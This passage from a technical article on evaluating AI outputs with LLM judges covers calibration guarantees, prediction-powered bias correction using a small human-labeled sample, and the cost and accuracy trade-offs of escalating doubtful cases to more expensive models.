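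All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of models and tested on another, and the target still held in more than 90% of splits. That is encouraging, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate can depend on its input, so a rate measured on one AI agent may not hold for the next. The guarantees also apply only to the average across all cases, so a pipeline with a certified 10% error rate could be wrong on every question about tax law if such questions are rare.

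Searching many thresholds and keeping the best can break the guarantee too, because one of them may pass by luck. Stopping at the first failure avoids this. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the *SCOPE* authors, searches over pairs of thresholds instead, and its stricter variant divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs tried.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Often a team doesn't need every verdict to be right. It wants to know what share of an assistant's responses are acceptable, or how often a new version beats the old one. A cheap judge's average may be biased, but a small human-labeled sample can measure the bias and remove it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimator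 as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat Y_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on a large unlabeled set. For each of the $m$ labeled responses, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ the human one, both 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

In an invented example, a program passes 72% of 10,000 responses. People then label another 200, drawn at random from the same source. The program passes 24 that people fail and fails 8 that people pass, so it overstates the pass rate by (24 − 8)/200 = 8 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 72 − 8 = 64%.

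The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{u - b^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the judge's true pass rate, $n$ the size of the unlabeled set, $u$ the share of labeled responses on which the judge and people disagree, and $b$ the bias. Here $u$ is 0.16 and $b$ is 0.08, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. If people passed 130 of the 200, the human labels alone would give 65% with a standard error of 3.4 points. The program has added as much precision as about 90 more human labels.

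A less accurate judge adds much less. With $u = 0.22$, about the committee's error rate on PAJAMA's test pairs, and no bias, the corrected estimate would be hardly more precise than the 200 labels alone. With $u$ much higher, the estimate would be less precise than the labels alone, and the team should ignore the judge or give it a smaller weight. Escalation helps by lowering $u$. The team can apply the correction to the whole pipeline's final verdicts, so the same random audit can serve both purposes. But the correction changes only the average, not the individual wrong verdicts, which matters if the verdicts are training labels.

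### When models get cheaper

Escalation saves $(1 - e)\,c_L$ per pair, minus the small cost of the programs, so the saving shrinks in proportion to the price of the LLM judge, but the accuracy lost on the kept pairs doesn't. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured the cost per judgment of current models. The next table applies those costs to a million pairs with 32.4% escalated. It assumes the LLM judge is 5.3 points more accurate than the programs on the kept pairs, as Gemma-3-12B was. Under that assumption, escalation produces about 36,000 more wrong verdicts than sending every pair to the LLM judge.

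| Model that judges the doubtful pairs | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Saved per million pairs | Saved per added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | $8,235 | 23 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | $343 | 1 cent |
| Jev | $0.044 | $30 | 0.08 cents |

Nobody has tested these models on PAJAMA's pairs, so the assumed gap could be wrong for any of them. But at Jev's price, $30 would hardly cover writing the programs and labeling the pairs that set the threshold. Then only speed could justify running the programs before the model. Jev takes 0.15 seconds to answer, while PAJAMA's programs judge 439 pairs per second.

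Prices have fallen much less for the top models. GPT-6 Astra costs $12 per 1,000 judgments, not far below the $15 to $18 that Huang and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. Sending only doubtful pairs to such a model still saves money, but a cheap model can now do the first round of judging. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's high-confidence judgments and sent the remaining 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. With the confidence threshold fixed in advance, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of its fee. The accuracy formula implies that Jev was about 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on the pairs that weren't escalated. The fee was more than 31% mainly because the escalated pairs cost more than average to judge.

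The pipeline saved less on harder questions. On two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points. The pipeline matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on these sets but had to escalate 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.
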